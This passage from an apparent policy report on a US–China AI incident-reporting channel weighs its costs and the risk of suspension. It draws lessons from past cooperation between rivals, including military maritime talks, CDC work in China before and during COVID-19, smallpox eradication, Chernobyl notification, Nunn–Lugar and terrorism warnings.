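The running cost is the easiest to estimate. A duty office, translators, secure computers and a few meetings a year would cost millions of dollars, perhaps the $10 million assumed earlier. Advocates who call a channel cheap usually mean this cost, and they are right that it is low.

The United States has made almost no public concessions to open the channel, though Beijing may be saving its demands for the talks on staffing and disclosure.

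US concessions to reopen suspended channels have ranged from none, for the climate talks, to the removal of one sanction, for drug cooperation. Neither is easy to value in dollars, but the cases show that the concession needed is not fixed in advance and depends on how badly Washington wants the channel back. Washington made a concession when drugs were killing tens of thousands of Americans each year, but refused to make one for a meeting between defence ministers.

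The value of disclosed information is hard to judge because none has yet passed over the AI channel. Earlier military exchanges give some reason for caution. Kan quotes Larry Wortzel, a former American army attaché in Beijing, who complained that Chinese officers received "broad access" to American warships, exercises and manuals. He said China showed the defence secretary "a hollow shell of a local headquarters" in return for a look at America's national command centre. But two other former attachés wrote in a 1999 report that the American military learned something from every visit. An incident report would reveal less than a tour of a warship, and a common template would make it obvious if one side kept leaving boxes empty. Still, a country with more advanced models has more to give away in each report.

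The Entity List decision drew political criticism at home within weeks. Cory Mills, a Republican congressman, called it a "dangerous precedent" and asked whether Washington would drop Huawei from the list next if China offered help on climate change, according to the South China Morning Post's *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis*. In a letter, Senator Blackburn's office accused the administration of handing the Chinese Communist Party a victory. Rayhan Asat, a Uyghur lawyer, told Ching that the treatment of her people also mattered to both parties. Biden's officials kept the deal despite the criticism, so the pressure was tolerable, but looser chip controls would provoke a much bigger fight.

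The largest cost of a channel may be that officials hold back on other policies for fear of losing it, a cost that never appears in a budget. In the illustrative example, the channel saves $500 million a year before the premium. Suppose that fear of losing it delayed the $14 billion arms package by one year. If the delay weakened deterrence by an amount worth 3.6% of the package's price, it would wipe out the whole year's saving. Nobody can observe this cost directly, because officials who drop a plan to avoid upsetting Beijing rarely announce it. The best protection is for an administration to decide beforehand that it will let the channel close rather than change its policy on Taiwan or chips.

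### Whether a shared channel can be a hostage

Elmgren and Koh think China will have little reason to demand concessions if both governments feel about equally threatened. The suspensions only partly support this. Beijing suspended talks on climate change and nuclear war, though both threaten China as well as the United States. Elmgren and Koh also prefer civilian hosts because they consider military bodies more exposed to political shocks. That doesn't fit the August 2022 list well either, since five of its eight items were civilian.

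A shared threat seems to shorten a suspension. Climate talks resumed after three months with no known concession. Drug cooperation, where most of the deaths were American, resumed after 15 months, and only once the United States had lifted a sanction. The arms control talks don't fit this pattern, perhaps because China, with the smaller nuclear arsenal, thought it had less to gain from them.

The reply's logic also has a problem. Suppose each government values the channel at $500 million a year. A three-month pause would then cost each of them $125 million in expected losses, a small sum because an emergency is unlikely in so short a period. If Beijing thought the pause had a reasonable chance of stopping a $14 billion arms sale, it could accept that loss even though it valued the channel as much as Washington did.

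By the same arithmetic, Washington should be willing to wait. It too loses only $125 million from the pause, so it has no reason to pay more than that to end it. A channel against rare disasters is thus easy to suspend, but the country that suspends it can get little for restoring it, at least while nothing is going wrong. Once a model is spreading through hospitals, a day's silence could cost more than years of ordinary suspension. Even if both governments fear AI equally in general, a particular accident could hurt one much more than the other, and the country suffering less could then demand a high price for reopening the channel.

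Publicity also makes a channel more likely to be suspended, because a suspension that nobody notices sends no signal. Freeman and McFarland point to the quiet talks that American and Chinese diplomats held from the 1950s until Kissinger's visit in 1971, even though neither government recognised the other. The talks may have been little more than "structured shouting matches", but they think the talks lowered the risk of war at several points. The incident channel, by contrast, began with a presidential announcement and a name that Trump chose. China would have less reason to suspend routine notices between technical offices.

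### The MMCA's 28 years

Godek and Elmgren argue that US–China dialogues can last if they are held regularly, keep to a narrow subject and benefit both sides. Their main example is the MMCA, which has lasted through several changes of government and at least three serious breaks. China suspended military contacts after the Belgrade bombing in 1999. The MMCA did not meet in 2007, when the two sides could not agree on its purpose. After the 2022 cancellation, the officers' working group next met in Honolulu, its first session since December 2021, according to VOV World.

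Since then the military maritime talks have kept to their timetable of two meetings a year. Officers met in Shanghai on 2–3 April 2025, just as Trump announced his worldwide tariffs, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025). They met again in Hawaii that November, after months of trade disputes, as Baird Maritime's *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese Navy says* reports. In December Washington announced its largest ever arms package for Taiwan, worth $11 billion, and China reacted angrily. But the next meeting still took place, in Honolulu in May 2026, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026).

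The latest session under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement ran from 18 to 20 November 2026 in Shanghai and discussed topics for 2027, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). By contrast, the crisis communications group created in 2020 met that month for only the fourth time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

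The three breaks add up to about three and a half years, or an eighth of the MMCA's life. If an AI channel were closed for the same share of the time, and emergencies were equally likely whether it was open or closed, its yearly saving would fall from $500 million to about $440 million. That estimate is reasonable for an escaped model or a pathogen, since the timing of those emergencies is unrelated to quarrels over Taiwan. It is too high for an accidental clash, because the channel would tend to be closed when the two countries' forces were closest together.

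The MMCA has also survived more easily because it requires so little. Kan describes the original agreement as talk "about talking", with no provision for communication during a crisis, and the two sides took eight years to hold a joint search-and-rescue exercise under it. At a meeting in October 2010, the Americans raised several dangerous manoeuvres by Chinese ships and aircraft. The Chinese officers rejected the possibility of an accident and said that another collision would be the fault of the United States alone. A body that reviewed AI incidents on those terms could meet twice a year indefinitely without establishing what caused them.

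## US–China health cooperation before and during COVID-19

American and Chinese disease specialists worked together almost daily for more than a decade, while officers who meet under the MMCA see each other twice a year. At least one American worked inside China's disease control agency. Both countries had reason to want early warning of a new respiratory virus, since one emerging in either country would soon reach the other. If standing technical contact can give rivals such a warning, it should have done so when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019.

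### What the two countries built after SARS

The cooperation grew out of China's cover-up of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new kind of pneumonia. SARS broke out in southern China in late 2002 and infected 8,096 people worldwide, killing 774. China waited more than two months to report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO), according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*. The delay was partly due to local officials hiding the outbreak from Beijing.

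American specialists first gained access through the WHO. Seligsohn recounts in *The Key Role of Multilateral Coordination in the U.S.-China Health Relationship* that two of them joined a WHO team that reached Beijing on 23 March 2003 and waited until 3 April for permission to visit the affected province. The permission came a day after the WHO issued its toughest travel warning yet. After Chinese officials admitted the scale of the outbreak in Beijing on 20 April, about 40 staff from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) travelled on United Nations papers to work in the WHO's Beijing office. Chinese leaders found it easier to accept help from an international body than from the US government.

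The CDC opened a Beijing office that year, according to its *China factsheet*. From 2004 it helped to run a two-year course for Chinese field epidemiologists, who go to outbreaks and trace their source. *US-China Health Relations During COVID-19* (Kaufman and Gallo, 2024) reports more than 2,000 investigations by Chinese epidemiologists from the programme. A 2005 memorandum between the two countries' health agencies provided for exchanges of specialists, laboratory materials and research findings.

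The influenza work is the best documented. Shu, Song and colleagues (2019) report in *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration* that China's surveillance network grew from 8 laboratories and 31 hospitals in 2000 to 408 laboratories and 554 hospitals in 2014. The Chinese government paid for most of the expansion, including $46 million in 2009, while the United States mainly supplied training and technical advice.

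As a new H1N1 influenza virus spread around the world in 2009, the US CDC gave China's national influenza centre the virus's genetic sequence, and the directors of the two countries' disease control agencies held regular conference calls. The Chinese centre used the sequence to make test kits for laboratories across China, and gave free kits to 13 other countries.

Four years later, China had the information first. Its influenza centre found a person infected with H7N9, a bird flu, and told the WHO on 31 March 2013, within a week of receiving the specimen. It then shared the virus with qualified laboratories abroad. Two CDC epidemiologists went to China to help analyse the data and design studies, and two senior Chinese scientists spent three months at the CDC learning to sequence the virus in more detail. This account comes from Shu and his co-authors, who were describing their own programme,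 but the reporting date is easy to check, and a week is very fast compared with the reporting of SARS. It helped that H7N9 came mostly from poultry and rarely spread between people, so reporting it did not mean announcing an epidemic.

The contacts were mostly limited to health scientists. During outbreaks of H5N1, another bird flu, after 2003, the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) promptly reported human cases. But China's agricultural authorities often missed sick birds, and the WHO did not receive the bird samples it needed.

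During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, American and Chinese teams worked together in Sierra Leone. *Establishing diagnostic training programs in resource-poor settings* describes how agencies from both countries trained laboratory staff there. The two governments then helped set up a disease control agency for Africa, which opened in January 2017. This was real cooperation, but in West Africa neither government had to admit to a failure at home. Officials told Seligsohn that Americans on the African project had begun to suspect China's reasons for wanting samples, though she found no public evidence to support the suspicion.

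### The decline before 2020

The 2005 memorandum expired in 2017 because the two sides could not agree on new terms, and the agencies' directors stopped holding their annual meeting the same year. In 2018 Beijing began to require that data from international research pass through government data centres before foreigners could use it. According to Kaufman and Gallo, it also failed that year to provide H7N9 samples despite repeated American requests, although it had consistently provided them before.

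*U.S. slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* (Taylor, 2020), a Reuters investigation, found that the CDC's staff in China had fallen from about 47 to 14 since Trump took office in 2017. The number of Americans dropped from eight to three, and most of the other losses were local Chinese employees. The US Agency for International Development and the National Science Foundation also closed their Beijing offices.

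The total is a poor measure of how many people might have noticed a new virus. *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020), a fact-check based on CDC figures, shows that the HIV/AIDS programme lost all 11 of its posts, a third of the 33 lost overall. The programme for detecting new outbreaks shrank from 14 people to five and lost all four of its Americans. The CDC's three remaining Americans in China were a director, an influenza expert and an information technology expert.

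Linda Quick, an American epidemiologist, held the most important of the lost posts, working inside China CDC as an adviser to the field training course. Her trainees were among the people China would send to an outbreak. She left in July 2019 after learning that her post would end in September, according to KFF's *CDC Epidemiologist Embedded With China’s Disease Control Agency Left Post In July*.

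People who had watched the withdrawal told Taylor that it might have made the pandemic more likely or harder to respond to. One American official blamed the withdrawal on politics, saying the White House saw the relationship as one-sided. The CDC said it had cut the adviser's post because of China's "excellent technical capability", and that its staffing had not hindered the American response. Budget was also a reason, since the money Congress had voted after the Ebola epidemic ran out in 2019 and the CDC had planned to shrink the programme to ten countries, excluding China. Scott McNabb, a former CDC epidemiologist, said, "The problem was China, not that we didn't have CDC people in China."

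### December 2019 to February 2020

The dates below come mainly from a chronology by the non-partisan Congressional Research Service and from the Associated Press investigation *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020), which is based on internal documents, interviews and recordings of WHO meetings.

| Date | Inside China | Contact with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December | A commercial laboratory has most of the virus's genome and tells Wuhan officials | None known |
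| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals urgent notices about unusual pneumonia | The notices leak online |
| 31 December | Wuhan announces 27 cases; China CDC sends a team | The WHO and the US CDC learn of the outbreak |
| 3 January | The National Health Commission forbids laboratories to publish without permission | China CDC's director, George Gao, tells the US CDC's director, Robert Redfield, about the cases |
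| 5 January | Three state laboratories and one in Shanghai have the full genome | The WHO, relying on Chinese information, reports no evidence of significant spread between people |
| 6 January | China CDC secretly raises its emergency level | Redfield formally offers to send experts |
| 11–12 January | The Shanghai team publishes the genome, and officials temporarily close its laboratory | Scientists everywhere can begin making tests |
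| 14 January | The top health official privately orders preparations for a pandemic | Chinese officials still call the risk of sustained human spread low |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people | WHO staff begin a two-day visit to Wuhan |
| 16 February | The epidemic is under tight controls | A joint WHO–China mission begins, with American members |

Doctors in Wuhan suspected a SARS-like illness before the end of December. Ai Fen, an emergency physician, shared a laboratory report that was positive for SARS, and Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, passed it to former classmates. On 3 January, police reprimanded Li and accused him of spreading false statements. He later caught the virus and died. For nearly two weeks that month, Wuhan reported no new infections while officials censored doctors who flagged suspicious cases. National experts could have checked those reports,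 since three teams from Beijing had investigated in the city by 19 January, according to the journal article *Corona Virus (COVID-19) “Infodemic” and Emerging Issues through a Data Lens*.

Health officials also stopped the laboratories from warning anyone. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans' *Timeline of the CCP’s Coronavirus Cover-up* (2020) repeats press reports that a provincial official told companies on 1 January to stop testing samples and destroy those they had. The national notice two days later let laboratories destroy samples or hand them to approved institutes. Chinese officials later said they wanted to keep the work safe and have several laboratories confirm the result. Some scientists considered this confirmation a reasonable precaution because Chinese researchers had blamed the wrong germ for SARS in 2003. But researchers told the Associated Press that China CDC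 staff also wanted to publish first and take the credit.

### The calls between Redfield and Gao

Redfield told staff of the Democratic-led Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that he knew Gao before the outbreak through a network of virologists and trusted him. He said they spoke four or five times in the first weeks of January (*Interview of Robert Redfield, M.D.*, 2022).

Gao first said that all 27 patients had links to a Wuhan market and that there was no evidence of spread between people. Redfield noticed that the patients included three family clusters, and doubted that whole families had caught the virus from the same animal. He also saw a flaw in the case definition, because doctors were counting only patients with a link to the market. He suggested looking for cases elsewhere in the city. According to Redfield, Gao called back a few days later to say that there were hundreds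 of cases with no connection to the market.

If Redfield remembered this correctly, an informal call between two scientists gave the United States a far more accurate picture than any official Chinese statement that week. *25 days that changed the world*, a New York Times account carried by Deccan Herald, reports that Gao became emotional on 8 January after acknowledging that the virus might be contagious. National Review quotes Gao as later telling an interviewer that his team had already suspected human-to-human spread. But the story of the 8 January call also comes from people who knew Redfield's version, so it does not independently confirm his memory. Redfield also told the House staff that he still had "no evidence" of human spread when China began its strict containment later in January, which is hard to reconcile with hundreds of cases unconnected to the market.

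Redfield had expected an invitation to send a team, since in the past Gao would simply have asked for one. This time Gao said he needed a formal letter to take to his superiors. Redfield emailed an offer within days and sent the letter on 6 January. The letter offered specialists in laboratory work and epidemiology, according to records obtained by American Oversight, a watchdog group. The health secretary, Alex Azar, also asked his Chinese counterpart, and Redfield recalled that Trump asked Xi. As far as Redfield knew, Beijing neither accepted nor refused. A month after the offer, the team was still waiting, The New York Times reported in February 2020.

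Seligsohn wonders whether the offer was well judged. Chinese laboratories could sequence a virus themselves, so the offer may have looked like a clumsy attempt to get a sample. That might explain a slow reply, but it does not explain why there was no reply for a month.

### What the delays cost

Chinese data gathered later suggest that the outbreak grew between 100- and 200-fold from 2 to 30 January, doubling about every four days. At that rate, it grew almost fivefold in the nine days between when a state laboratory first sequenced the virus and when a sequence was published. A virologist in Bangkok had sequenced part of the genome of a sick traveller's virus by 9 January, but could not identify it because China had published nothing to compare it with. Thailand confirmed the case only after the Shanghai team released its sequence.

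Redfield said the CDC developed a test within seven to ten days of receiving the published viral sequence. But a week's earlier warning would have saved lives only if governments had acted on it, and the American record gives reason to doubt that the United States would have. Seligsohn finds that the CDC chose not to use a test developed by the WHO and apparently made little use of what an American expert learned on the February mission to China.

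That mission gave the United States more access than it had obtained on its own. But China kept many of the mission's members out of Wuhan, including at least one American, according to another Republican document, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *CCP WHO Co-Conspirators in COVID-19 Cover-up Spread* (2020). Kaufman and Gallo say the United States reached the city through a WHO team early in the pandemic. Both accounts can be true if some Americans went to Wuhan and others didn't.

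Cooperation then collapsed on both sides. The United States evacuated most of its remaining health staff from China, and in July 2020 Trump gave notice that it would leave the WHO. When China ended its strict controls in late 2022, it declined donated American vaccines that worked better than its own, even though many elderly people there were dying.

### Withheld information or neglected contacts

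There are two main explanations for the failure of January 2020. Chinese officials may have withheld information, both at the local level in Wuhan, below the national scientists, and at the health ministry, above them. Or the two governments may already have let their working contacts weaken so much that no warning could pass between them.

The WHO's experience is strong evidence that officials held information back. It had staff in Beijing and a legal right to prompt reports, and it was not part of the American cuts. Yet its top official in China complained that Chinese authorities were giving it information "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. Chinese authorities also kept Hong Kong scientists off a fact-finding mission. Even within China CDC, many staff did not know that the agency had raised its emergency level, and a laboratory technician learned of the new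 virus from The Wall Street Journal, so an American adviser working there could easily have known as little.

The best evidence that cooperation had decayed is the change in how the two agencies dealt with each other. Gao had once been able to invite American teams himself, and the lapsed memorandum had provided for such exchanges. Seligsohn reports that the remaining Americans in Beijing had no regular contact with China CDC during the outbreak. If Quick had still been there, a former trainee in Wuhan might have told her about infected hospital staff or patients with no link to the market. Thomas Frieden, Redfield's predecessor under Obama, told Greenberg that the missing staff might have got Washington critical information sooner.

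China refused to share H7N9 samples in 2018, and the CDC page that Greenberg cites still listed 47 staff in March 2019. Unless that page was badly out of date, most of the office was still in place when China began to withhold material, so staff cuts can't explain the refusal. The expired memorandum or the growing trade dispute might explain it.

China reported H7N9 quickly in 2013, when its relationship with the United States was strong, and delayed reporting COVID-19 in 2020, when the relationship was weak. This fits the explanation that the decay of the relationship led to the delay, but it is weak evidence because officials had far more reason to keep quiet about a disease spreading easily in a city of 11 million people. They might have delayed in 2013 too if H7N9 had been as contagious.

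Government files probably hold better evidence. Records of the National Health Commission's discussion of Redfield's letter would show whether it wanted to keep out all foreigners or Americans in particular. Messages between the CDC's Beijing office and Chinese field epidemiologists would show whether the Americans asked questions and got no answers, or no longer knew whom to ask. Notes taken during the Redfield–Gao calls would show when Gao disclosed the wider outbreak. It would also help to know whether any other government with close ties to China CDC learned more than the Americans.

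On the public evidence, withheld information explains most of the failure. Neglected contacts probably mattered most in the last days of December, before the commission's order, when doctors were talking freely and an American with friends in the training programme might have heard about the outbreak. Hearing four days earlier would have meant learning of the outbreak when it was half the size. After 3 January, even a well-staffed office would have needed Chinese colleagues willing to break an official order.

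The second of the four conditions for a useful message held well. Gao kept talking to Redfield, whereas Chinese defence ministers have refused calls for months. But Gao could not invite a foreign team or freely publish what his own laboratory knew. A Chinese AI safety specialist could likewise be happy to take an American colleague's call but need permission to say what had gone wrong.

### What remained in 2025 and 2026

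The two agencies still work together. The CDC's March 2026 fact sheet lists training, influenza and tuberculosis projects, and efforts to detect diseases that pass from animals to people. Since early in the pandemic, the agencies have held regular online exchanges on subjects such as measles and mpox. China CDC's *Director Wang Jianwei Meets with Dr. Jeanette Rainey* (2026) describes a friendly farewell in May for the acting head of the American office, whose deputy promised to keep supporting technical exchanges.

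Unofficial contacts continue too. In September 2026 a leading Beijing hospital and the China Medical Board, an American foundation, renewed their partnership for five years, according to Xinhua's *Chinese hospital, U.S. foundation carry forward century-old ties, eye global health challenges* (2026). But the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Healthcare Consensus Agreement* (2026) records that American and Chinese experts who met in Hangzhou in June 2026 agreed that conditions for health cooperation had worsened over the previous year. Both governments increasingly treat medical research and health data as matters of national security.

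The CDC's future abroad is also uncertain. *New Plan Scales Back C.D.C.'s Work on Diseases Abroad* (Mandavilli, 2026) reports officials' fears that a State Department plan could close about a third of the agency's 60 country offices within three years. The State Department denies that its decisions are causing any closures. CIDRAP's *Some CDC foreign offices shutting their doors* reports that the offices in Angola and South Sudan had shut by October. No closure of the Beijing office has been made public.

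The United States completed its withdrawal from the WHO in January 2026, according to Asia Times' *From charity to connectivity*. American experts had entered China as members of WHO teams in 2003 and again in February 2020, when Beijing had not answered Washington's own offer. In the next outbreak, they may need a direct invitation from China.

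## How rivals have cooperated against disease, nuclear accidents and terrorism

The United States and the Soviet Union also worked together through the WHO during the Cold War. Their campaign against smallpox was one of the two governments' most successful joint efforts, though the United States had ignored the Soviet proposal for seven years.

### Smallpox, 1958 to 1980

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the WHO's annual assembly to eradicate smallpox worldwide. The assembly had rejected a similar idea as unrealistic three years earlier. According to Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative*, Zhdanov made a practical case. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936, but travellers from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan still brought in hundreds of cases a year. Richer countries were paying indefinitely for vaccination at home, and a joint campaign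 would cost them less. He promised 25 million doses a year of a freeze-dried vaccine that would keep in hot countries without refrigeration.

The American delegates showed little interest. Washington was funding a WHO malaria campaign in which the Soviets had no part, and Zhdanov's plan looked like a bid to take the lead. The assembly adopted the goal in 1959, but for several years the programme had a budget of only $100,000 to $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four field staff.

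By 1965 mosquitoes were growing resistant to DDT, the malaria campaign was failing, and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poor countries. President Johnson wanted an inexpensive, uncontroversial way to show that the United States would cooperate, and in May he promised to help end smallpox by 1975. He did not need to trust Moscow to make that promise. Some of his officials told American audiences that healthier countries would be better able to resist communism. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* concludes that the Cold War first delayed the smallpox campaign and later drove it.

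Smallpox was still killing about two million people a year when the WHO began its main effort in 1967. The programme cost $98 million, not counting what the affected countries spent. The United States paid $25 million of this directly and more through the WHO, while the Soviet Union donated nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion vaccine doses. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

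An American, Donald Henderson, ran the programme from Geneva, although the Soviets had wanted one of their own scientists. A Soviet official, Dmitry Venediktov, later told him that Moscow had "checked [him] out" and would support him fully. Henderson settled problems with the quality of Soviet vaccine privately to spare the Soviets embarrassment. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the advanced analysis of samples, much as American and Chinese influenza laboratories later shared their work. Manela thinks it helped that political leaders paid little attention once they had approved the campaign. It also helped that the WHO could take the credit, which neither superpower would have conceded to the other.

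### The smallpox weapon and the Aralsk outbreak

While Soviet health officials were donating vaccine, the Soviet military was developing smallpox as a weapon. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) calls it perhaps the most powerful biological weapon the Soviet programme had produced by then. In about 1972, Soviet leaders approved a larger secret programme based on genetic engineering. According to *The Role of Brincidofovir in Preparation for a Potential Smallpox Outbreak*, Ken Alibek, a Soviet official who defected, said this programme made tons of weaponised smallpox. Eradication made the weapon more dangerous because countries stopped vaccinating once the disease was gone.

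The weapon probably escaped in the summer of 1971. Tucker and Zilinskas (2002), in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, published a translation of a Soviet report on an outbreak in a port on the Aral Sea. Ten people fell ill, and the three who had never been vaccinated died. The first patient had been on a research ship that passed within about 15 kilometres of an island where the military tested biological weapons. The Soviet report concluded that she had caught the disease on shore, but she said three decades later that she had never left the ship. Alan Zelicoff, a physician who analysed the report, concluded that an open-air weapons test had infected her. Henderson rejected Zelicoff's suggestion that the strain might resist vaccines, but agreed that the outbreak was further evidence of Soviet weapons work. (Zilinskas's 2016 paper dates the outbreak to 1972 and counts five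 deaths, but the Soviet report was written in the autumn of 1971.)

Moscow kept the outbreak secret, although WHO rules required governments to report smallpox and Soviet specialists were helping to find cases abroad. It had probably caused the outbreak itself. The deception did not ruin the eradication campaign, which needed Soviet vaccine and laboratory work but no admissions from the Soviet military. An AI incident channel would depend much more on honesty, since its main purpose is to carry reports.

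### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

At 1:23 am on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. Soviet officials did not warn any foreign governments. On the morning of 28 April, a worker set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. The staff first suspected their own reactor, but readings from elsewhere in Sweden and the wind direction soon pointed to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. At nine that evening, Moscow time, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences, almost 68 hours after the explosion and roughly 12 hours after the Forsmark alarm.

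An earlier warning could have reduced the harm. People absorb much less radioactive iodine if they take ordinary iodine shortly before exposure. Poland, which detected the fallout itself, began handing out iodine on 29 April and reached more than ten million children within days. If it had been warned on 26 April, it could have started before the radioactive cloud arrived. Soviet children suffered most from the secrecy because many kept drinking contaminated milk, the main source of the radiation behind thousands of later thyroid cancers.

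The Soviet government became more open when it needed help. On 29 April its diplomats asked experts in Sweden and West Germany how to put out a graphite fire, and an American bone-marrow specialist was soon treating victims in Moscow.

Before the Chernobyl explosion, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had drawn up voluntary guidelines for reporting accidents that might affect other countries, but they made no visible difference. In May 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international warning system, and governments adopted a binding agreement on 26 September, five months after the explosion. *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) records that it came into force a month later. By the time it was adopted, Moscow had little left to hide about Chernobyl, and its neighbours badly wanted a commitment to report future accidents.

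The convention applies when an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could affect safety in another country. The government responsible must immediately tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send the information they need to limit the harm. According to the text in the Irish Statute Book, this includes the facility involved, the established or assumed cause, and how the accident is likely to develop. Each government names a contact point available at all hours, like the officers at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

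Under the convention, as under the US–Soviet accidents agreement of 1971, the government that had the accident makes the first judgement about whether it is serious enough to report. The convention covers military reactors, but reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is optional. The five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those too.

Governments have reported some accidents much more readily than others. Japan told the IAEA about trouble at the Fukushima power station within hours of the tsunami of March 2011, when television cameras were already pointed at the plant. Even so, the agency's head soon asked publicly for faster and fuller information. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. The IAEA asked governments where it had come from, but none admitted releasing it. A large group of scientists later traced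 it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denies this. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to harm anyone, so even if Russia had admitted a release, it could have argued that it had no duty to report it.

In August 2019 an explosion during a Russian weapons test on the White Sea killed at least five people. Several Russian stations in the global network that detects nuclear tests then stopped sending data. The convention seems to work best for civilian accidents that other countries can already detect, when a report can add the cause and likely course.

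### Paying to secure Soviet weapons

In late 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed, many Americans feared that unpaid guards or scientists would sell its weapons to terrorists or hostile governments. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored a law that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle them. Their programme grew and lasted more than two decades. For 2013, President Obama requested about $880 million for this and related work in the former Soviet states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

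The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's final tally of the programme's results, the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), lists 7,616 warheads deactivated out of 13,300, as well as 926 long-range land-based missiles, 155 bombers and 33 missile submarines eliminated. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all the nuclear weapons on their territory. Arms control treaties already required many of these cuts, so the programme wasn't solely responsible for them, but the new governments would have struggled to pay for the work themselves.

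Russia was admitting a weakness here, which governments usually avoid. It had little reputation left to protect after the Soviet collapse, and the admission brought in money and equipment. In return, American officials wanted to visit sensitive sites to check how the money was spent. As Russia grew richer, the money mattered less and the visits became harder to accept. In 2012 Moscow announced that it would not renew the original agreement, and the two governments replaced it with a narrower one the next year.

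Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 ended most of the remaining US–Russian cooperation on nuclear security. At a meeting in a Moscow hotel that December, Russian officials said that Rosatom, the state nuclear company, would no longer accept American help to improve security at a number of sites, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015). The US Senate and successive administrations had also changed their views of the Nunn-Lugar programme many times, according to Dvorkin's *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program* (2015).

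Nunn–Lugar reduced p, the yearly chance of a catastrophe, by removing or guarding weapons before anyone could steal them. It was probably a bargain, but it was expensive. Obama's 2013 budget request for the program was 88 times the $10 million a year assumed for running an AI channel. Nunn–Lugar would also be hard to repeat with China, which doesn't need American money to guard its laboratories and would be unlikely to let American inspectors in.

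### Warnings about terrorists

American intelligence agencies have a "duty to warn" people whom others plan to kill. Asiedu and Jacobson (2024), in *US warning Russia about a terror attack*, explain that the policy extends to adversaries. According to The Jerusalem Post, the agencies may stay silent if the intended victims are terrorists or criminals, or if a warning would endanger American or allied personnel or operations.

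Russia sent one of the best-known warnings in March 2011, when its security service, the FSB, wrote to the FBI about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, an ethnic Chechen living near Boston. The FSB said he followed radical Islam and was preparing to join underground groups in southern Russia. An FBI agent searched databases and interviewed Tsarnaev and his parents, and the bureau closed the case in June after finding no link to terrorism. The Inspectors General (2014) who reviewed the affair for four American agencies report that the FBI asked the FSB for more information in August and October, and that they found no sign of a reply.

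In January 2012 Tsarnaev flew to Russia, as the FSB had predicted, and stayed for six months. A customs officer probably told the FBI agent about the trip, perhaps on a sticky note, but nobody reopened the case. On 15 April 2013 Tsarnaev and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 200.

The Americans had taken the warning seriously at first, but it had little detail, described a danger to Russia and didn't mention an attack in Boston. Russia also held back its best evidence, a recorded telephone call in which Tsarnaev and his mother discussed jihad. The call would probably have led the FBI to investigate further, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Withheld Information on Boston Marathon Bombing Suspect, Report Says* (2014). The FSB may have kept the call because sharing it would have shown a rival whose telephones it could listen to. The inspectors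 thought that Tsarnaev's trip should have prompted more investigation, but that they could not know whether different decisions would have stopped him.

In December 2017 the CIA told Russia that an Islamic State cell was planning to attack the Kazan Cathedral in St Petersburg. The FSB arrested the suspects and said it had found explosives, and President Putin telephoned Trump to thank him. Relations were already bad, as the United States had sanctions on Russia and was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. But Russian officers could check the tip by finding and searching the suspects, so they didn't have to trust the CIA's motives.

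On 6 March 2024 the CIA privately warned Russian officials of a plot by ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, according to *Why Russia’s Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024). The next day the US embassy publicly told Americans to avoid large gatherings in Moscow for 48 hours, but no attack occurred in that time. On 19 March, two days after Russia's presidential election ended, Putin called such warnings "outright blackmail". Three days later, gunmen killed 144 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of Moscow.

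American officials said they had named the hall as a possible target, according to *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack*. The Russian state news agency TASS said the information was too general, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Blame game* (2024) reports. Both could be partly right if the Americans knew the place but not the gunmen's names or the date. When the 48 hours passed without an attack, the warning probably looked like a false alarm, and its publication just before an election made it look like an attempt to embarrass Putin. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Crocus City Hall Concert Attack* (2024) adds that the Kremlin afterwards treated the warning as "proof" of American involvement, which shows that a government that warns a hostile rival risks being suspected of involvement itself.

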